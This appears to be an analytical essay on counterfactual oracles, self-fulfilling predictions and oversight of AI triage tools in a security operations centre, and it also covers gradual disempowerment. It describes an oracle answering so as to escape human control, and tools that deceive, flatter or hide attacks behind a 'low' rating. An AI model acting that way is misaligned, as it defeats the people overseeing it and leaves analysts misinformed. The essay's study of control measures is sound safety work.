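In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke later modelled the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that gets its highest reward for escaping human control. If any possible answer would lead people to release it, this oracle gives that answer.

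They also ran a small experiment that involves no escape, in which a neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company makes a profit of *x* if nobody reads the prediction. If investors do read it, they react, and a prediction of *p* changes the profit to

0.7*x* + 0.6*p*

Suppose someone trains the network on predictions that investors read. Its prediction is exactly right when *p* = 0.7*x* + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 1.75*x*. For a company that would have made 6, the network learns to predict 10.5, and the company makes 10.5. The network learns this only by reducing its errors, yet its prediction raises the profit by 4.5.

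Armstrong and O'Rourke instead trained what they call a counterfactual oracle. In a small random share of cases, the software hides the oracle's answer from everyone and later scores it against what happened. In all other cases, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no score for it. The oracle learned to predict 6, the company's profit if nobody reads the prediction. When investors read it, the profit is 7.8, so the prediction is wrong by 1.8.

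*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. For example, if a tool warns that someone will steal Friday's wages and an analyst locks the attacker out, the theft doesn't happen. If the tool is scored on whether its predictions come true, that useful warning counts as a mistake.

A security operations centre can't let attacks run their course to check whether hidden warnings were right. It could hide the tool's output on a random 1% of alerts, have analysts investigate all of them, and train the tool only on those findings. For the organisation with 4,500 alerts a day, that means investigating 45 alerts a day, which would take seven and a half hours. If 1 in 10,000 alerts is real, the sample would include a real attack about once every 222 days, so most attack examples used for training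 would have to be planted.

The tool's answer also has to be hidden completely. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking another the same question. A SOC would make this mistake if it hid one product's verdict while a second product showed analysts much the same one.

The main weakness of this research is Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumption that the oracle pursues reward with unlimited intelligence. They assume this because a safeguard that works against such an oracle should also work in easier cases. That is a reasonable way to design safeguards, but it doesn't show how likely such an oracle is. Drexler disputes the assumption, arguing that training a system with rewards need not produce an agent that seeks them. His criticism doesn't apply to the profit example, because the network in that example has no goal.

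### Four replies

A vendor can train its tool on fixed expert judgements instead of analysts' reactions. Microsoft's experts, for example, ranked incidents without seeing the tool's scores. A tool trained on such rankings isn't rewarded for getting analysts to click on or close alerts. But the vendor's interests can still influence the tool if the vendor picks the experts, and the judgements go out of date as attacks change.

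This reply fails when the tool can recognise attacks that the experts can't, because the tool still scores best by repeating the experts' beliefs, including their mistakes. If the experts grade its written arguments instead, they are reacting to what the tool shows them, so training again favours whatever persuades them. Real outcomes are a better standard, but the SOC needs a way to find out what they were.

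Using several competing services might limit deception by any one of them. Drexler proposes using AI systems to criticise other systems' plans, and argues that deceptive cooperation between them would be fragile. Park cites an economic model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which advocates present selective evidence, but the losing side's right to appeal restrains them. In a SOC, one service could list the evidence that the payroll login is harmless, and another could list the evidence that it is an attack.

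If the SOC renews whichever product its analysts like best, competition gives both vendors a reason to write pleasing summaries. Even when both services have far more information than the analyst, competition helps if one can point to something the analyst can check, such as a travel request that belongs to another employee. It fails when the dispute depends on evidence that nobody in the SOC understands, because the analyst will side with the more persuasive service.

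Limiting the tool to narrow tasks is the most robust of these protections, because it doesn't depend on the overseer understanding the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. A severity label with four levels fits this design and carries at most two bits. A ranking of ten incidents fits less well, because it has 3,628,800 possible orders and can carry nearly 22 bits. A written explanation can carry far more.

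They also require a separate score for each answer, because an oracle scored on a whole series could give answers that are safe individually but dangerous together. This is a reason to score a triage tool on each alert rather than on its monthly total of closed cases. But a narrow output limits only the kinds of harm a tool can do, since a rating of "low" can hide an attack from an analyst as effectively as a page of misleading text.

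The person's remaining power is to reject a proposal or ask for more. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) holds that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Drexler sets a lower standard for emergencies, suggesting that someone short of time could glance over the proposals, which should all be good, and "make a quick, gut choice". That person would be in almost the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, who has the right to decide but little control over the result.

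A footnote in their paper describes a more hopeful case. If one of the options would do harm, and the subordinate has evidence about it that the boss can verify immediately, the boss can refuse every proposal until the subordinate rules that option out. Similarly, an analyst can refuse to close the payroll login without a link to an approved travel request. This works even if the analyst knows much less than the tool, provided the evidence is easy to check and waiting is safe.

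Asking for another recommendation may get the same one again. In Park's model, a vendor's training limits how far customers can move a system's recommendations with prompts or extra context. If the system favours one option with probability *p*, the smallest shift that could bring it to an even split is

−½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*))

The smallest shift that can reverse the recommendation is 0.51 when the system favours the option 90% of the time and 1.61 when it does so 99% of the time. If the vendor's limit on the shift is lower, the customer can't reverse the recommendation by asking differently.

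When the tool closes an alert without showing it to an analyst, the analyst has no chance to reject the closure. The power to reject is also weak when nobody in the SOC can check the tool's claims, because the analyst can't tell when rejecting them would be wise.

### Gradual disempowerment

Whole institutions could lose real authority in a similar way. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that steady improvement in AI could disempower people even if no AI system seeks power. Companies and governments currently respond to people partly because they need people's work. As AI outcompetes people in almost every role, these institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Politicians might still pass laws, but AI systems would advise on which ones to pass and how to write them.

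*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, finds this unconvincing as a separate risk because the most plausible versions either need AI with the wrong aims or leave a few people in control. People who earned no wages could still own the capital and receive the income from it. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would be warned that they were about to lose control, and could cooperate to prevent it. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an improvement, which corresponds to the row in the authority table where *α* is 1.

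Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People organise, resist and change their minds about technology, and Jedlička expects this to redirect or even reverse technology's course.

Both criticisms count against the claim that everyone would lose control. But the reply about truthful advisers assumes that people will have them and listen to them. An adviser trained by a vendor on customer satisfaction could say only true things and still leave out unwelcome facts. The rough notes accept a similar possibility in their strongest version of the threat, in which companies sell assistants that subtly flatter people and most customers prefer AI that plays down the risks.

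People can resist a loss only if they notice it. Workers notice when they lose their jobs, but analysts may not notice that they no longer see a certain kind of alert. A security operations center (SOC) has an advantage over a society here, because it can run the same queue with the labels hidden, plant test attacks, and change vendors if the results are bad.
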